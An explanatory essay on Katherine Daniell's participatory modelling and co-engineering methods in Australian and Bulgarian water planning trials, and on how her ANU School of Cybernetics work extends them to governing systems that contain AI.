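# Katherine Daniell's participatory modelling and co-engineering methods as groundwork for AI governance

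## Participatory modelling and the idea of co-engineering, to 2010

Katherine Daniell is an Australian academic who studies how organisations involve people in decisions about complicated systems. She first studied rivers and estuaries and, since 2019, has studied systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Her water research centres on two ideas. Participatory modelling means building and using a shared description of a system, on paper or by computer, with the people who have a stake in it. Co-engineering is her term for the collective work of initiating, designing and implementing such a process when several parties share power over it. She worked out both for water planning, about a decade before she turned to AI. Applying them to AI governance, the rules, institutions and practices by which people make and check decisions about building and using AI, is a later extension that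 has to be justified separately.

Daniell trained in engineering, arts and public policy. In 2008 she completed a doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and AgroParisTech in Montpellier, with the thesis *Co-engineering participatory modelling processes for water planning and management*. Her funders included CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Cemagref, a French public research institute. From 2019 to 2022 she was the first convenor of ANU's master's degree in applied cybernetics, the study of how systems of people, machines and environments regulate themselves through feedback. In July 2026 her staff page, *Professor Katherine Daniell*, listed her as Director of the ANU School of Cybernetics.

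### Participatory modelling

A water agency planning for a river that supplies a town, farms and oyster beds would once have hired hydrologists to build a computer model of flows and pollution, and would have acted on their forecast. An oyster grower who loses income under that plan could object that she cannot see how the model works, that it may leave out what growers care about, that its inputs are uncertain, and that nobody chose the hydrologists to decide how much a ruined harvest should count. Daniell names the same weaknesses in expert-built models (transparency, scope, uncertainty and legitimacy) in her 2012 book, *Co-Engineering and Participatory Water Management*. She adds a practical weakness, which is that a single institution rarely has all the relevant knowledge, or all the resources to carry out its own decisions.

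In participatory modelling, the grower, a farmer and the town's engineer build the model together. They might begin by drawing boxes and arrows on a large sheet of paper. The farmer draws an arrow from fertiliser to crop yield, the grower draws one from fertiliser to algal blooms, and the engineer admits that the town's sewage works feeds the same blooms. Later the group may put numbers on the arrows and run a simulation, or find that the drawing is enough. In *A Framework for Clarifying “Participation” in Participatory Research to Prevent its Rejection*, Barreteau, Bots and Daniell (2010) deliberately define "model" broadly, as any representation of a system that is stable enough to support a discussion about it, including equations, computer code, diagrams and games.

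Daniell uses the French researcher Nils Ferrand's definition of participatory modelling, in which stakeholders explicitly set out several points of view and reflect on them together over a series of semi-structured decision cycles. In *Towards an art and science of decision aiding for water management*, an early statement of the method, Daniell, White and colleagues (2006) ran these cycles from the first naming of a problem to monitoring after the decision. They wanted to capture tacit knowledge, which people hold from experience and may never have written down, as well as explicit knowledge.

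Practitioners use the approach under many names and for different purposes. In shared-vision planning, the parties want a management decision, and managers tend to lead the work. Companion modelling is meant to foster mutual learning, often through role-playing games, and researchers usually lead it. On the imaginary river, a shared-vision exercise succeeds if the town and the farmers agree on a pollution limit, but a companion-modelling exercise could succeed without that agreement if the farmer came to understand why the grower dreads heavy rain.

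Daniell, White and colleagues (2010) draw this contrast in *Co-engineering Participatory Water Management Processes* and offer advice based on it. They suggest that organisers who want action on the ground include in their team a manager with access to funds or executive authority, perhaps as leader. Where the parties do not yet trust one another or share clear goals, they suggest that a research-led process may be a better way to start. They call this advice "grounded speculation", which is a fair description because it rests on a comparison of two projects.

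### From a messy situation to a recommendation

To get from shared drawings to a decision, Daniell adapted a sequence of steps from Alexis Tsoukiàs, an operations researcher at Université Paris-Dauphine. Tsoukiàs (2003), in *On the concept of decision aiding process*, describes how a client, who has a problem and knows the field, works with an analyst, who knows methods, to produce a representation of the problem situation, a problem formulation, an evaluation model and a final recommendation. *Real world decision-aiding*, by Daniell, Mazri and Tsoukiàs, reports how she used this scheme in the Lower Hawkesbury, an estuary north of Sydney, and what stakeholders did at each step.

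To describe the situation, the analyst asks who has a problem, why it is a problem, who decides, how committed the client is, and who will bear the consequences. Tsoukiàs writes the result as a triplet, P = ⟨A, O, S⟩, where A is the set of participants, O the stakes each brings, and S the resources each commits to their own stakes and to other people's. For example, an oyster grower's stake is clean water, and her resources might include years of notes on when the water quality declined. In the Hawkesbury, stakeholders wrote values, issues and goals on cards and sorted the cards in small groups. They then filled in sheets on the actors and resources linked to the most important cards.

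Formulating the problem means turning that description into a question that a method can answer. Formally, it is Γ = ⟨A, V, Π⟩, where A stands for possible actions (A means something different in the other triplet), V for the points of view from which people will judge the actions, and Π for the problem statement. Tsoukiàs gives the example of a client who wants new buses. The analyst can frame the task as choosing a supplier, choosing one offer, or choosing a combination of offers. The first framing suggests a long partnership, the second implies that all the buses will come from the same firm, and only the third allows for several firms. Much of the outcome depends on this step, so it matters who takes it. In the Hawkesbury the stakeholders supplied values and issues, but the organisers did most of the formulating between workshops. Daniell turned the values into points of view, the document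 review turned the issues largely into a list of risks, and the team sent the result back to the stakeholders to consider.

The evaluation model is where most textbooks on decision theory begin. Tsoukiàs lists its parts as M = ⟨A*, {D, E}, G, U, R⟩:

- A*, the alternatives to compare
- D and E, the dimensions on which to describe them and a scale for each dimension
- G, the criteria that express preferences
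- U, a structure for the uncertainty
- R, the operators that combine everything into an overall result

On the river, the group might compare fencing cattle out of the creeks with upgrading the sewage works, and someone would have to put a money value on a lost harvest. Tsoukiàs insists that technical choices, such as the type of scale or the rule for adding scores, are not neutral either. In the Hawkesbury, representatives of agencies and industry rated the risks and watched a spreadsheet combine their ratings into a weighted average.

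A recommendation applies the formal answer to the real situation. The analyst checks whether it still holds when the data or operating conditions change, and whether stakeholders accept it as legitimate. In the Hawkesbury process, stakeholders drew maps of strategies for treating the risks and gave their views on who should be responsible, which indicators would show progress and which actions should come first. Daniell synthesised the maps, and the consultants compared them with existing plans before drawing up the final table of actions.

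Tsoukiàs designed his scheme for one client and one analyst, but river management rarely has a single client. To fit the scheme to many organisations, Daniell drew on earlier work by Ostanello and Tsoukiàs on the "interaction space", an informal arena that forms when several actors bring their separate concerns to a common issue. People who represent an organisation there can often promise little, because they answer to superiors and members who are absent. Daniell and colleagues therefore allow for several problem statements, perhaps one from each actor, and for a set of recommendations instead of one. They also divide the actors into core participants who meet, associated stakeholders who do not, and the project team that organises the work. One person can belong to more than one group, and the team has to expect to return to earlier steps as the absent stakeholders respond.

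The scheme was less tidy in use. Daniell found herself collecting parts of the evaluation model while stakeholders were still describing the situation. Contributions were sometimes hard to classify, since "good water quality" could be a stake, a resource, a point of view or a criterion. She still found the scheme useful when designing workshops, and one entry in it, the uncertainty structure, prompted her to have participants rate how much anyone knew about each risk. In *Decision aiding in participative contexts* (2014), the same three authors, Mazri, Daniell and Tsoukiàs, make a more basic criticism. They argue that the focus on client and analyst leaves other stakeholders little explicit room to shape the process. Organisers should therefore give reasons for choosing to include or exclude someone at a given step.

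### Co-engineering

In a large project, usually more than one person decides who comes to the workshops, what the workshops are about and which methods they use. Daniell asks who these organisers are, whether they have the knowledge and legitimacy for the job, and whether anyone monitors them. Studies of participation had given them little attention.

Daniell and colleagues define a co-engineering process as three successive phases: co-initiation, co-design and co-implementation. In co-initiation, the parties find one another and settle why the process should exist and on what terms. In co-design, they choose the participants, methods and timetable. In co-implementation, they run the workshops and use the results. The phases overlap, and teams move back and forth between them. Both teams that Daniell studied kept redesigning their workshops after the workshops had begun. The process is co-engineered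 because the members of the project team share some power over objectives, design, choice of methods and implementation. It ends when the team disperses, often once there is an agreed action plan and day-to-day management takes over.

Daniell and colleagues use "engineering" for any effort to formulate goals and then to design and manage systems that help attain them, and they deny that this has to be mechanical. They quote the Australian engineers' code of ethics, which calls engineering "a creative process" that serves the welfare of the community. On this view, people can engineer a decision process as well as a bridge. They add "co-" because they are interested in engineering as a social activity, done by people who have to get along. Manufacturers and software firms had already used "co-engineering", but often as a contraction of "concurrent engineering", which is about the timing of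 tasks. The word is still somewhat uncomfortable, since Daniell and colleagues observe that each organiser would like to "engineer" participation to achieve his or her own goals, and they describe the organising teams as new centres of power.

Co-design is the term closest to co-engineering, and it has at least three uses in this literature. Daniell uses it for the middle phase of co-engineering, in which the team plans the process. In the tradition following the systems theorist C. West Churchman, it often refers to stakeholders designing things together, which corresponds to Daniell's co-implementation. Barreteau, Bots and Daniell use it more narrowly, for researchers and stakeholders building a model jointly, with no researcher translating what the stakeholders contribute. A project can include plenty of co-design in this last sense while a single official decides who takes part, in which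 case it is participatory but not co-engineered.

Co-engineering differs from ordinary project management in how objectives are set. A project manager usually receives a goal, a budget and a contract, and coordinates people to deliver. In the Hawkesbury, the contracted project manager was one of three main co-engineers, and the team kept renegotiating the process despite a public tender and a signed contract. Handbooks of public participation cover the tasks well enough. James Creighton's, for instance, lists roles such as spokesperson, facilitator and media specialist, but it has little on how people with different aims work together. Daniell and colleagues concede that research on negotiation, leadership and teams covers these relations. Their fairly narrow claim to novelty is that they found no one who had followed a whole co-engineering process in participatory water management.

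### Two processes to manage

The central claim of the 2010 paper is that good results require managing two participatory processes, the stakeholders' and the project team's own. The processes are nested, in that the team decides how planning will be organised, the stakeholders then produce a plan, and the plan changes what happens to the water. In the 2012 book, Daniell ties these levels to the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who separated day-to-day operational choices from the collective and constitutional choices that set the rules for them. Co-engineering belongs among the rule-setting choices.

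The organising team's choices affect who takes part and what they produce. If the river team holds its workshops on weekday mornings, the officials will come but many of the farmers will not, and the plan will reflect their absence. Stakeholders can also influence the team. In the Bulgarian project, on floods and droughts in the Upper Iskar basin, one group of stakeholders got team members to argue on their behalf for a change of scope. Some people have both roles. The Hawkesbury's estuary manager was a stakeholder in the plan as well as one of its organisers, so he could protect his interests in the team's meetings, an opportunity that residents did not have.

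Daniell's hypothesis is that co-engineering *can* critically affect a participatory process and its outcomes. A couple of well-documented cases could establish this, but not how often it happens or which kind of team does best. Daniell and her co-authors leave the question about teams to future research. They also wonder whether the team's own work might need participatory methods, a "co-engineering" of the co-engineering process. Taken literally, this idea has no natural stopping point, because whoever organised that process would have to negotiate it too.

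### Who takes part in which step

Daniell, Mazri and Tsoukiàs use an everyday example to show how much "participation" can cover. A woman who comes home from work can tell her husband that they are going out to dinner, tell him that she wants to and ask what he thinks, ask whether he would prefer dinner or the theatre, or ask what they should do tonight. He has some part in the evening in every case, but only the last question lets him set the agenda.

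Barreteau, Bots and Daniell worry about people who accept one of these offers believing it is another. Disappointed participants tend to refuse the next invitation, whoever sends it, so the three researchers treat the reputation of participatory research as a public good that any careless project can damage. No institution controls the use of the label, as institutions do for French regional wines. The researchers think it is futile to define real participation, and instead ask organisers to be explicit about who supplies information and who controls its use, when each party becomes involved, and who will meet whom.

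Barreteau and colleagues distinguish four roles in the exchange of information: stakeholder, policy maker, researcher and model. One person may hold several of the human roles, and a model counts as a kind of actor because it takes in information and gives out something different. Control means the ability to filter or transform information before passing it on. Two of their cases show why a single scale of participation misleads. In the Orange River basin in southern Africa, stakeholders helped to build the model but had no control over its use. In the Vecht catchment in the Netherlands, stakeholders only discussed the model with researchers, who kept the final modelling decisions, but they controlled what happened to it afterwards. Ranking the cases by involvement in building the model puts the Orange River higher, but a farmer who fears what officials will do with data on his water use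 might well prefer the Vecht. Barreteau and colleagues therefore refuse to call any pattern of participation superior.

Timing matters because early choices limit later ones. The oyster grower can make sure that oysters are in the first conceptual model if she helps to draw it, but if she joins only to help collect salinity readings, she is an informant working after others have decided what counts. How participants are grouped also matters. Barreteau and colleagues cite a project in Uganda whose organisers had to rearrange the groups because women felt inhibited in front of men. Mixing people who disagree may produce more learning, but it can silence some of them, and those who expected a different kind of meeting may feel trapped.

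Under the framework, researchers should write a plan that covers all three matters, discuss it with people before they agree to take part, keep a logbook of departures from the plan, and hold a debriefing after each interactive stage. The plan can change, provided that participants know the rules for changing it. This is sensible, but by 2010 nobody had tested whether it prevents disappointment. The framework grew out of experience in two European water projects, neither of which had applied it. It is also written mainly for the researchers who lead a process. In a co-engineered process, they share the lead with officials and consultants, any of whom may later want to change who attends which workshop, and a plan that only the researchers feel bound by will not stop them.

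## The Australian and Bulgarian trials and the 2012 book

Daniell studied co-engineering by joining two project teams and recording how they argued. One team was preparing a management plan for the Lower Hawkesbury estuary, north of Sydney. The other was running workshops on floods and droughts in the Upper Iskar basin, in the Sofia region of Bulgaria. Both teams made a large change to the stakeholder process after it had started, and Daniell took part in both arguments.

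### How she studied the teams

Daniell used intervention research, in which the investigator takes part in changing a situation and learns from what happens. In Australia she proposed a participatory modelling method to the team. In Bulgaria other researchers had designed the process, largely from a method she had co-written, and she joined partway through. Both teams debated and altered the method, and she drew on the experience to adjust the theory behind it. Working inside the teams gave her access to meetings that an outside researcher might never have heard about. It also gave her a stake in the events she was describing, since her doctoral thesis needed a participatory process to analyse.

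Daniell and colleagues therefore also gathered evidence from other people. In each country, an outside evaluator who was not responsible for the results attended every workshop and some design meetings. The evaluators gave participants questionnaires of 10 to 25 questions, watched for signs of discomfort between people and held informal interviews. Daniell kept notes on the negotiations and interviewed five fellow co-engineers, one in Australia and four in Bulgaria, for one and a half to six hours each. She and her colleagues compared all this with e-mails, minutes and some video recordings.

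The outside evaluators were not fully independent. In Bulgaria, a university colleague of the local organiser carried out the evaluation, and the project paid for it. In Australia, the evaluator, Natalie Jones, later became a co-author of the 2010 paper. The evaluation also drew partly on the "Protocol of Canberra", a framework for comparing projects of this kind that Daniell co-authored. Jones, Perez and colleagues proposed it in *Evaluating Participatory Modeling*.

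Daniell and colleagues interpreted the disputes using five modes from negotiation theory. The modes depend on how much a negotiator cares about her own outcome and about the other side's. If she cares only about her own, she is distributive, and defends a position and tries to win. If she cares about both, she is collaborative and looks for a solution that gives each side what it needs. She is accommodating if she gives way to keep the other side content, and avoiding if she puts little effort into either outcome. Compromising falls in the middle, with each side giving up part of what it wanted. One meeting can pass through several modes. Daniell and colleagues counted it as a move towards collaboration when people on both sides had learned about their own and each other's aims.

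*Participatory risk management approaches for water governance*, by Daniell, Coad and colleagues, presents both trials as examples of participatory risk management. The trials differed in most other respects.

| | Lower Hawkesbury, Australia | Upper Iskar, Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|
| Main driver | A local council that wanted a plan | Researchers who wanted to test a method |
| Stakeholder process | Three workshops over four months | 15 workshops over a year, plus two rounds of interviews |
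| Participants | 38, with an average of 22 per workshop | About 135, with an average of 8 at the first 13 workshops and 26 at the last two |
| Payment | None from the project | The project paid participants, and paid senior officials more |
| People with a co-engineering role | 15 | 30 |

An appendix to the 2010 paper gives the number of paid participants in Bulgaria as 60, and Daniell and colleagues do not reconcile this with the total of 135. The average attendances add up to about 156, so if 135 different people had attended, hardly anyone would have come twice. That does not fit a process built around six continuing groups. The 135 may include people who only gave interviews, or count some people more than once.

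### Leaving out the residents in the Lower Hawkesbury

By 2006, management plans covered only half of the estuary and its tributary creeks. Hornsby Shire Council, one of the local governments on the estuary, proposed a single regional plan in cooperation with neighbouring Gosford City Council. Disease had killed many of the estuary's oysters in 2004, toxic algal blooms threatened the rest, and residents objected to discharges from sewage works. The council's estuary manager wrote Daniell's method into the public tender, and she offered her work free of charge. One consultant rang her before bidding to agree on the number of workshops, and he won the contract to manage the project. At the first project meeting, the estuary manager asked the team to follow the Australian and New Zealand risk management standard, which none of them had used.

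The first workshop brought agencies and residents together and went well. Daniell and colleagues credit its methods with reducing confrontation between community members and a water agency over treated sewage. The organisers told everyone to expect invitations to two more.

A month before the second workshop, the consultant proposed cancelling it and the third. He said that the team had gathered an enormous amount of information and could finish the work more efficiently in-house. Daniell objected that this contradicted his earlier argument for participation, that stakeholders would make decisions that consultants otherwise have to justify with formal analysis. He then offered to keep the third workshop, on strategies, but thought a large group would find the risk assessment too difficult. She answered that a larger group would know more. He suggested a small group of experts, and she said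 that stakeholders would not see its judgements as legitimate, because assessing risks is subjective. Up to this point the negotiation was distributive, and neither had explained what lay behind their position.

The estuary manager, who had been silent until then, said he needed the support of the state agencies, which would eventually pay for much of the plan, and suggested a workshop for agencies only. Officials might also speak more freely there, since meetings with residents could be confrontational. Daniell warned of a backlash, but the manager thought most community members would understand, even if they were not pleased. The consultant listed four options (no workshop, experts only, agencies only, or everyone) and proposed that the manager choose. Daniell agreed, having realised that her thesis required a participatory process but did not require everyone at every meeting. The manager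 chose the agency-only workshop. Residents and local user associations lost their invitations, but industry and commercial representatives kept theirs because the team thought they might have money to carry out the plan.

The agency workshop did what the estuary manager had hoped. Of its 20 participants, 13 answered a question about whether the activities had helped them share their views; 11 agreed and two neither agreed nor disagreed. One person praised the "good, honest discussion" in the open comments. The answers suggest that the officials valued the meeting, but they cannot show that excluding residents helped, because the team never ran the same exercise with residents present. The questionnaire also went only to people who attended the workshop.

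One community member who had lost her place phoned the consultant and asked to attend anyway, but he refused. At the third workshop she wrote that her exclusion had been a "very disempowering experience", and that the agency meeting could still have gone ahead if the organisers had explained it differently. By then Daniell and the evaluator knew she was disappointed. The evaluator interviewed her during a break, and Daniell made a point of encouraging the previously excluded participants to speak. The woman ended her questionnaire by calling the process well intentioned. It was decent of Daniell and the evaluator to respond as they did, but it compromised the evaluation, because the person measuring the woman's reaction was also trying to improve it. Daniell and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator had become a co-engineer.

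The dispute also affected the team. The evaluator saw tension between Daniell and the consultant at the second workshop, and Daniell admitted that she trusted him less. She learned only later that he was managing several other projects and had very little time, which seems to have been his real reason for wanting fewer workshops. If he had said so at the start, they might have discussed how to share the work. The published account comes mostly from one side of the dispute. The 2010 paper has a co-author from Hornsby Shire Council but none from the consulting firms.

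Another change came during the workshops, when stakeholders proposed altering the agenda and the team agreed conditionally. According to the paper's appendix, this built trust between stakeholders and the team but left the validity of the risk model open to question.

Daniell had wanted to ground the evaluation in decision theory, but the team lacked the time to collect people's weightings and the expertise to explain the mathematics, so it settled for a weighted average. An average can hide a severe problem. With equal weights, a risk that scores 5 on one value and 1 on three others averages 2, the same as a risk that scores 2 on all four. In *Real world decision-aiding*, Daniell and colleagues concede that this approach may compromise the meaning of the final numbers. Water quality came out as a low priority, although every participant had expected it to be medium or high. Daniell got almost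 no reaction when she raised the problem with the model, and the participants later accepted the ranking. They seem to have trusted the number because they trusted the organisers. That made the process run smoothly, but it also meant that participation legitimised a result Daniell doubted.

The ratings did little to narrow the agenda, since none of the 16 risks was rated acceptable and all went forward for treatment. The draft plan had 149 strategies, 32 of them shortlisted. Both elected councils accepted the final version in March 2009, after a period of public comment. Their acceptance is the firmest outcome of either trial, but the workshops' contribution to it is harder to judge because Hornsby had planned to produce a plan from the beginning. Daniell also describes the process as efficient in time and budget, but there was no similar plan made without workshops to compare it with.

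### From floods and droughts to floods in the Upper Iskar

The Bulgarian process was part of AquaStress, an EU-funded research project on water stress. A forum of local stakeholders had asked for help coping with floods and droughts and getting institutions to work together. Three researchers from outside Bulgaria designed the process at a meeting in Paris in July 2006. They planned six groups: citizens and local officials from the flood-prone municipality of Elin Pelin, citizens and organised interests from Sofia, local officials from drought-prone Samokov, and national policy makers.

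A Bulgarian university researcher, whom Daniell and colleagues call the regional partner, organised the work locally. At first she said she did not understand the process, expected nothing in particular from it and would give it only minimal support. When the Bulgarian facilitator left for a longer-term job just before the fourth round of workshops, the regional partner took over the facilitation. Daniell joined at about the same time, as a doctoral student of the French research director.

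The team had planned to use software from another part of AquaStress to compare flood and drought strategies in the final workshop. Daniell doubted this would work because the groups had produced few clearly defined strategies, and she thought participants deserved something useful after a year of meetings. The French institution's project manager came to agree with her after visiting residents who had recently had floods. Soon afterwards, the regional partner learned in Brussels that EU structural funds would be available for flood management. She asked whether the workshop could produce an action plan for the flooded area, which was on the list of priority regions.

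The research director had good reasons to object. Nobody would test the software, the workshop would largely leave out drought, and a plan for Elin Pelin would matter less to participants from elsewhere. He gave way because the rest of the team wanted the change. He and Daniell then designed the new workshop together, but the regional partner disliked their idea of splitting participants into sector groups. The director rebutted the partner's objections by e-mail and she gave in, writing that "this is your study, you are the experts". The paper classes her response as accommodating, though it sounds more like annoyance. The disagreement eased when Daniell reached Bulgaria and they could talk face to face. They kept most of the design but shortened the day so that the policy makers would stay to the end.

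The workshop produced an action plan with projects that the region could use in funding applications. All 28 people present at the end agreed that the meeting "was important and deserved to be held", 15 of them entirely. That result is weak evidence that the switch was worthwhile, because earlier workshops had scored about as well, the participants were paid, and the four-point scale had no neutral option. The plan is better evidence, but Daniell and colleagues do not report whether it brought in any money. However, AquaStress missed several of its research objectives, as the director had predicted, while Daniell met all of hers.

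### Diversity, language and who leads

Both trials support Daniell's main hypothesis, that co-engineering can critically affect a participatory process. In each case, a reader can trace how a few people in a meeting changed who assessed the risks or what the plan covered. The further lessons Daniell and colleagues draw are less well supported.

They conclude that diversity in a project team can be an opportunity as well as a difficulty if the team manages it well. The Hawkesbury meeting is a fair illustration, since the estuary manager knew what the agencies needed, which neither of the others had thought of. However, the condition about good management makes the claim hard to refute, and they had no uniform team for comparison. They also noticed more conflict when team members had the same roles, but could not tell whether it improved or harmed the work.

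Daniell and colleagues' most surprising conclusion is that a language barrier can help. Because the workshops had to be in Bulgarian, the foreign researchers, who might otherwise have kept running them, had to leave that to local people. Over the year the Bulgarians gained skill and began to argue for their own goals. This explanation is plausible, but the facilitator's departure also gave the regional partner more control, and the prospect of EU money gave her something to argue for. The Bulgarians had also shown some power early on, when they overruled the foreign researchers on the choice of citizen representatives. Daniell and colleagues accept that deliberately sharing power without a language barrier might work even better, which is more useful advice because few organisers can choose to have a language barrier.

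*Real world decision-aiding* goes further on leadership than the cautious advice in the 2010 paper. Daniell and colleagues recommend supporting processes that managers drive, because decision-makers who regard a process as their own are more likely to act on the results. Analysts lose some control over the methods in such processes, as happened with the Hawkesbury risk model. The two trials are consistent with this recommendation, but they would be consistent with others too. The Australian process was shorter, had a single commissioned product and drew on volunteers who already knew the estuary. Any of these could explain why it ended in an adopted plan.

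Neither trial showed whether participation improved water management. Carr, Blöschl and Loucks (2012), in *Evaluating participation in water resource management*, give participation two aims: improving management of the resource and involving people democratically. Daniell's questionnaires and observations mostly concern the second. For the first, she can cite two plans, but no evidence of cleaner water in the Hawkesbury or less flood damage in Elin Pelin.

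### The 2012 book

*Co-Engineering and Participatory Water Management* is the fullest account of this research. Daniell gives each trial its own chapter and compares them on context, methods, leadership, ethics and participants' evaluations. One ethical question is payment, since senior officials in Bulgaria were paid more than citizens for attending the same workshops. The Australian project paid nobody, but officials there attended on salary while many residents and business people covered their own costs. Nobody complained about these arrangements in either country.

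The book also reports a pilot in Montpellier, which Daniell used to adjust her evaluation and to ask whether participatory modelling needs a simulation model. Three further cases cover a river restoration in Germany's Dhünn basin, farmers' water use on the Mitidja plain in Algeria, and water and sanitation on Tarawa in Kiribati. Daniell uses these cases to enrich the discussion and examines them in less depth than the two main trials.

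Drawing on these disputes, Daniell advises that analysts need to be able to negotiate as well as model, and should expect to defend their role throughout a project. For the Hawkesbury, she also tried out a table that compares each organisation's preferred actions with its authority and resources. A council might learn from the table that only a state agency can pay for something the council wants, and open a negotiation.

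Christine Kirchhoff, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed Daniell's book for the *Journal of the American Water Resources Association* in 2013. She thought it filled an important gap, and she praised the detail of the two main cases and the guide to best practice. She was less happy with the first half, where the literature reviews cover many topics in little depth and the central ideas become clear only midway through the book. She also noted that the Montpellier pilot involved nine students, so it could test little beyond the procedure. Kirchhoff assessed the book as scholarship and did not check whether the method works elsewhere.

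The nearest evidence for that comes from other practitioners. In *Try, try again*, Sterling, Zellner and colleagues (2019) pooled lessons from what they count as more than 200 years of combined experience in participatory modelling. They conclude that managing participation matters as much as building the model, and that a team needs people who can build relationships and handle conflict. Their conclusions agree well with Daniell's, though they too are the judgement of people who run such projects.

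They also warn that inviting everyone can worsen an imbalance of power if weaker participants cannot contribute, but that keeping powerful people out to protect weaker ones raises the question of who decides. In the Hawkesbury, the team instead left out residents so that officials, who already controlled the money, could talk comfortably. There may have been a case for this, but it was not the usual case for separate meetings, which is to protect weaker participants, and the residents had more reason to resent it.

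Two years later, *What's left before participatory modeling can fully support real-world environmental planning processes* (2021) provided a broader check. It reviewed a random sample of 60 published case studies and concluded that the approach probably still needs significant work before it can fully support such planning. The sample may make the field look more successful than it is because, as Sterling and colleagues point out, researchers are often discouraged from publishing their failures.

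## From river basins to systems that contain AI, since 2019

Daniell's move towards AI began in 2019, when she started convening a master's degree in applied cybernetics. The degree started as a pilot at ANU's Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, known as the 3A Institute. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell had founded the institute in September 2017, after about two decades at the chip maker Intel. She founded it in partnership with Data61, the data-science arm of CSIRO, according to *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, an article on the news site InnovationAus. The institute's aim was to create "a new branch of engineering" for AI and cyber-physical systems, as the ANU School of Cybernetics puts it. A cyber-physical system senses its surroundings, computes on the data and acts on the physical world.

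In 2021 the institute became the School of Cybernetics. ANU lists Bell as its director until 2023, and Daniell took over in 2024.

### Why the School looks past AI

The School gives its reasons in the essay *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*. "AI" is a loose label that can cover machine learning, robotics and data mining, yet people who use products built on these techniques call them search engines or voice assistants. The School prefers to study cyber-physical systems, such as drones and driverless cars, together with the people and environment around them. The essay quotes the writer Mary Catherine Bateson, whose parents took part in the early cybernetics conferences. She thought cybernetics had split into computer science and systems theory, and that society had neglected the theory in favour of "marketable gadgets".

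There is also a practical argument for this view. Suppose a program predicts algal blooms in an estuary. A false alarm wastes a boat trip if the forecast goes to a council officer who then collects a water sample, but it costs a grower a week's income if the forecast automatically closes the oyster harvest. An inspector who tested only the program would miss this difference, because the program is identical in both cases.

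The approach suits machines in a particular place better than it suits a general-purpose language model, which may be used in thousands of settings at once. Someone studying such a model would have to choose one of those settings before the advice to look at the whole system was much use.

### The 2019 article and its questions

In a short article for policymakers on the website Policy Forum, Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019) argue against starting policy by settling the definition of AI, because AI is several technologies in many different places. They say that ten experts will define it in ten ways. Any system that contains AI also uses materials and energy, is for sale in a market and affects people's lives. They say that a single definition erases some of the perspectives and relationships that shape how such a system behaves.

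Policymakers already deal with this kind of mess in health, education and defence, where a decision in one area affects the others. Since the 1970s they have increasingly borrowed ideas from systems thinking, such as the feedback loop, in which the result of an action influences the next action. For example, a valve opens when a sensor detects that the soil is dry, and closes when the sensor detects that the soil is wet. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who proposed cybernetics in the 1940s, considered how to apply such ideas to society. A government uses feedback when it watches what a rule does and then revises it. Bell and colleagues conclude that governing cyber-physical systems for the public good means continually asking questions, drawing on perspectives from across the system, and expecting the system to change.

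They are right that a definition settles little, but regulators still need one, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to it. The ANU School of Cybernetics itself later gave the OECD's definition in the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence for People*, its report with AFRAN for a 2025 summit.

The article offers a set of questions that the 3A Institute had begun to develop:

- Context and boundaries: In what setting does the system operate, and how can people decide where it ends?
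- Autonomy: Does all or part of the system have autonomy, and how much can it decide without an operator or other constraints?
- Agency: Does the system have agency? Does it act or use power for somebody else? Does it bear responsibility, and which laws, controls and restrictions apply to it?
- Assurance: What are the concerns about safety, ethics, risk, security and policing, and what would reassure people that they are safe?
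- Indicators: What should people measure, how will they monitor performance, and what would success look like? How can they keep the measures in line with the future they want?
- Interfaces: Where do people meet the system, and how will they know that they are dealing with it? What form does the contact take, and how might it change the system?
- Purpose: What do people want to achieve with the system?

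Autonomy, or how much a machine does without a person, is easy to confuse with agency, which concerns whom the machine acts for and who is accountable for the result. Bell and colleagues put purpose last but call it the most important.

### An illustration: one irrigation network, two stakeholders

On the imaginary river with the town, the farms and the oyster beds, the farmers install an automated irrigation network. Probes measure soil moisture, software combines the readings with weather forecasts, and motors open and close the channel gates. A farmer and the oyster grower at the river mouth each answer the seven questions.

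The farmer draws the boundary around the channels, fields and pumps because he is paying for them. The grower includes the estuary because her beds become saltier when less fresh water comes down the river. If the farmer's boundary is adopted, nobody has a reason to ask the grower the other six questions.

On autonomy, the farmer wants the software to run the gates at night while he sleeps. The grower accepts that in a normal season, but wants a person to approve each withdrawal when the river is low. They agree that the software acts for the farmers, but not on who is responsible if it takes too much water in a dry week. The farmer would blame the supplier's program, and the grower would blame the farmer, who holds the water licence.

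Their fears also differ. The farmer worries that a dead sensor will kill his crop or that a hacker will open the gates, and a good service contract might reassure him. The grower is not a party to that contract, so she would want a record of every withdrawal, checked by somebody the farmers do not pay.

The farmer's indicator is tonnes of crop per litre, while the grower's is flow and salinity at the river mouth. The first can improve while the second gets worse. If the network halves the water each field needs and the farmers use the saving to plant more fields, the river's flow does not increase. It may even fall, because some of the excess water from the old irrigation used to drain back into the river.

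The farmer's interface is a phone app with a button to override the software. If the software learns from the overrides, farmers who add water on hot days will train it to do the same, so using the button changes the system. The oyster grower has no override button and learns what the network has done from the state of her oysters.

When they finally discuss purpose, the farmer wants more crop from the same water, while the grower wants the same crop from less water, with the rest left in the river. Engineers could build the network for either purpose, perhaps with a cap on total withdrawals for the grower's. If they had discussed purpose first, the farmer and the grower would have understood sooner why they disagreed about indicators. The questions are good at revealing this kind of disagreement, but Bell and colleagues do not explain who should answer them or what to do when the answers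 conflict.

### The 2023 review of water systems

Daniell returned to water with *Cyber-physical systems in water management and governance* (2023), a review article in *Current Opinion in Environmental Sustainability*. She led the work, with researchers from the School of Cybernetics, ANU's Fenner School of Environment and Society and its Institute for Water Futures. They reviewed recent applications in rural, urban and coastal settings, then considered how the technologies connect to people, policy and ecosystems.

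*New water governance research sheds light on the need for cybernetic approaches*, the ANU School of Cybernetics' news release about the review, describes several of these applications. Smart meters record water use, and other devices find leaks in city pipes and irrigation networks. Monitoring systems predict algal blooms or detect contaminants. At dams, sensors help operators prevent floods and monitor the structure's condition. On farms, software uses data from drones, satellites and ground sensors to schedule watering to suit the crop, soil and weather. Daniell points out in the release that the systems differ in autonomy. A leak detector may only inform a person, for instance, while an irrigation scheduler may act by itself.

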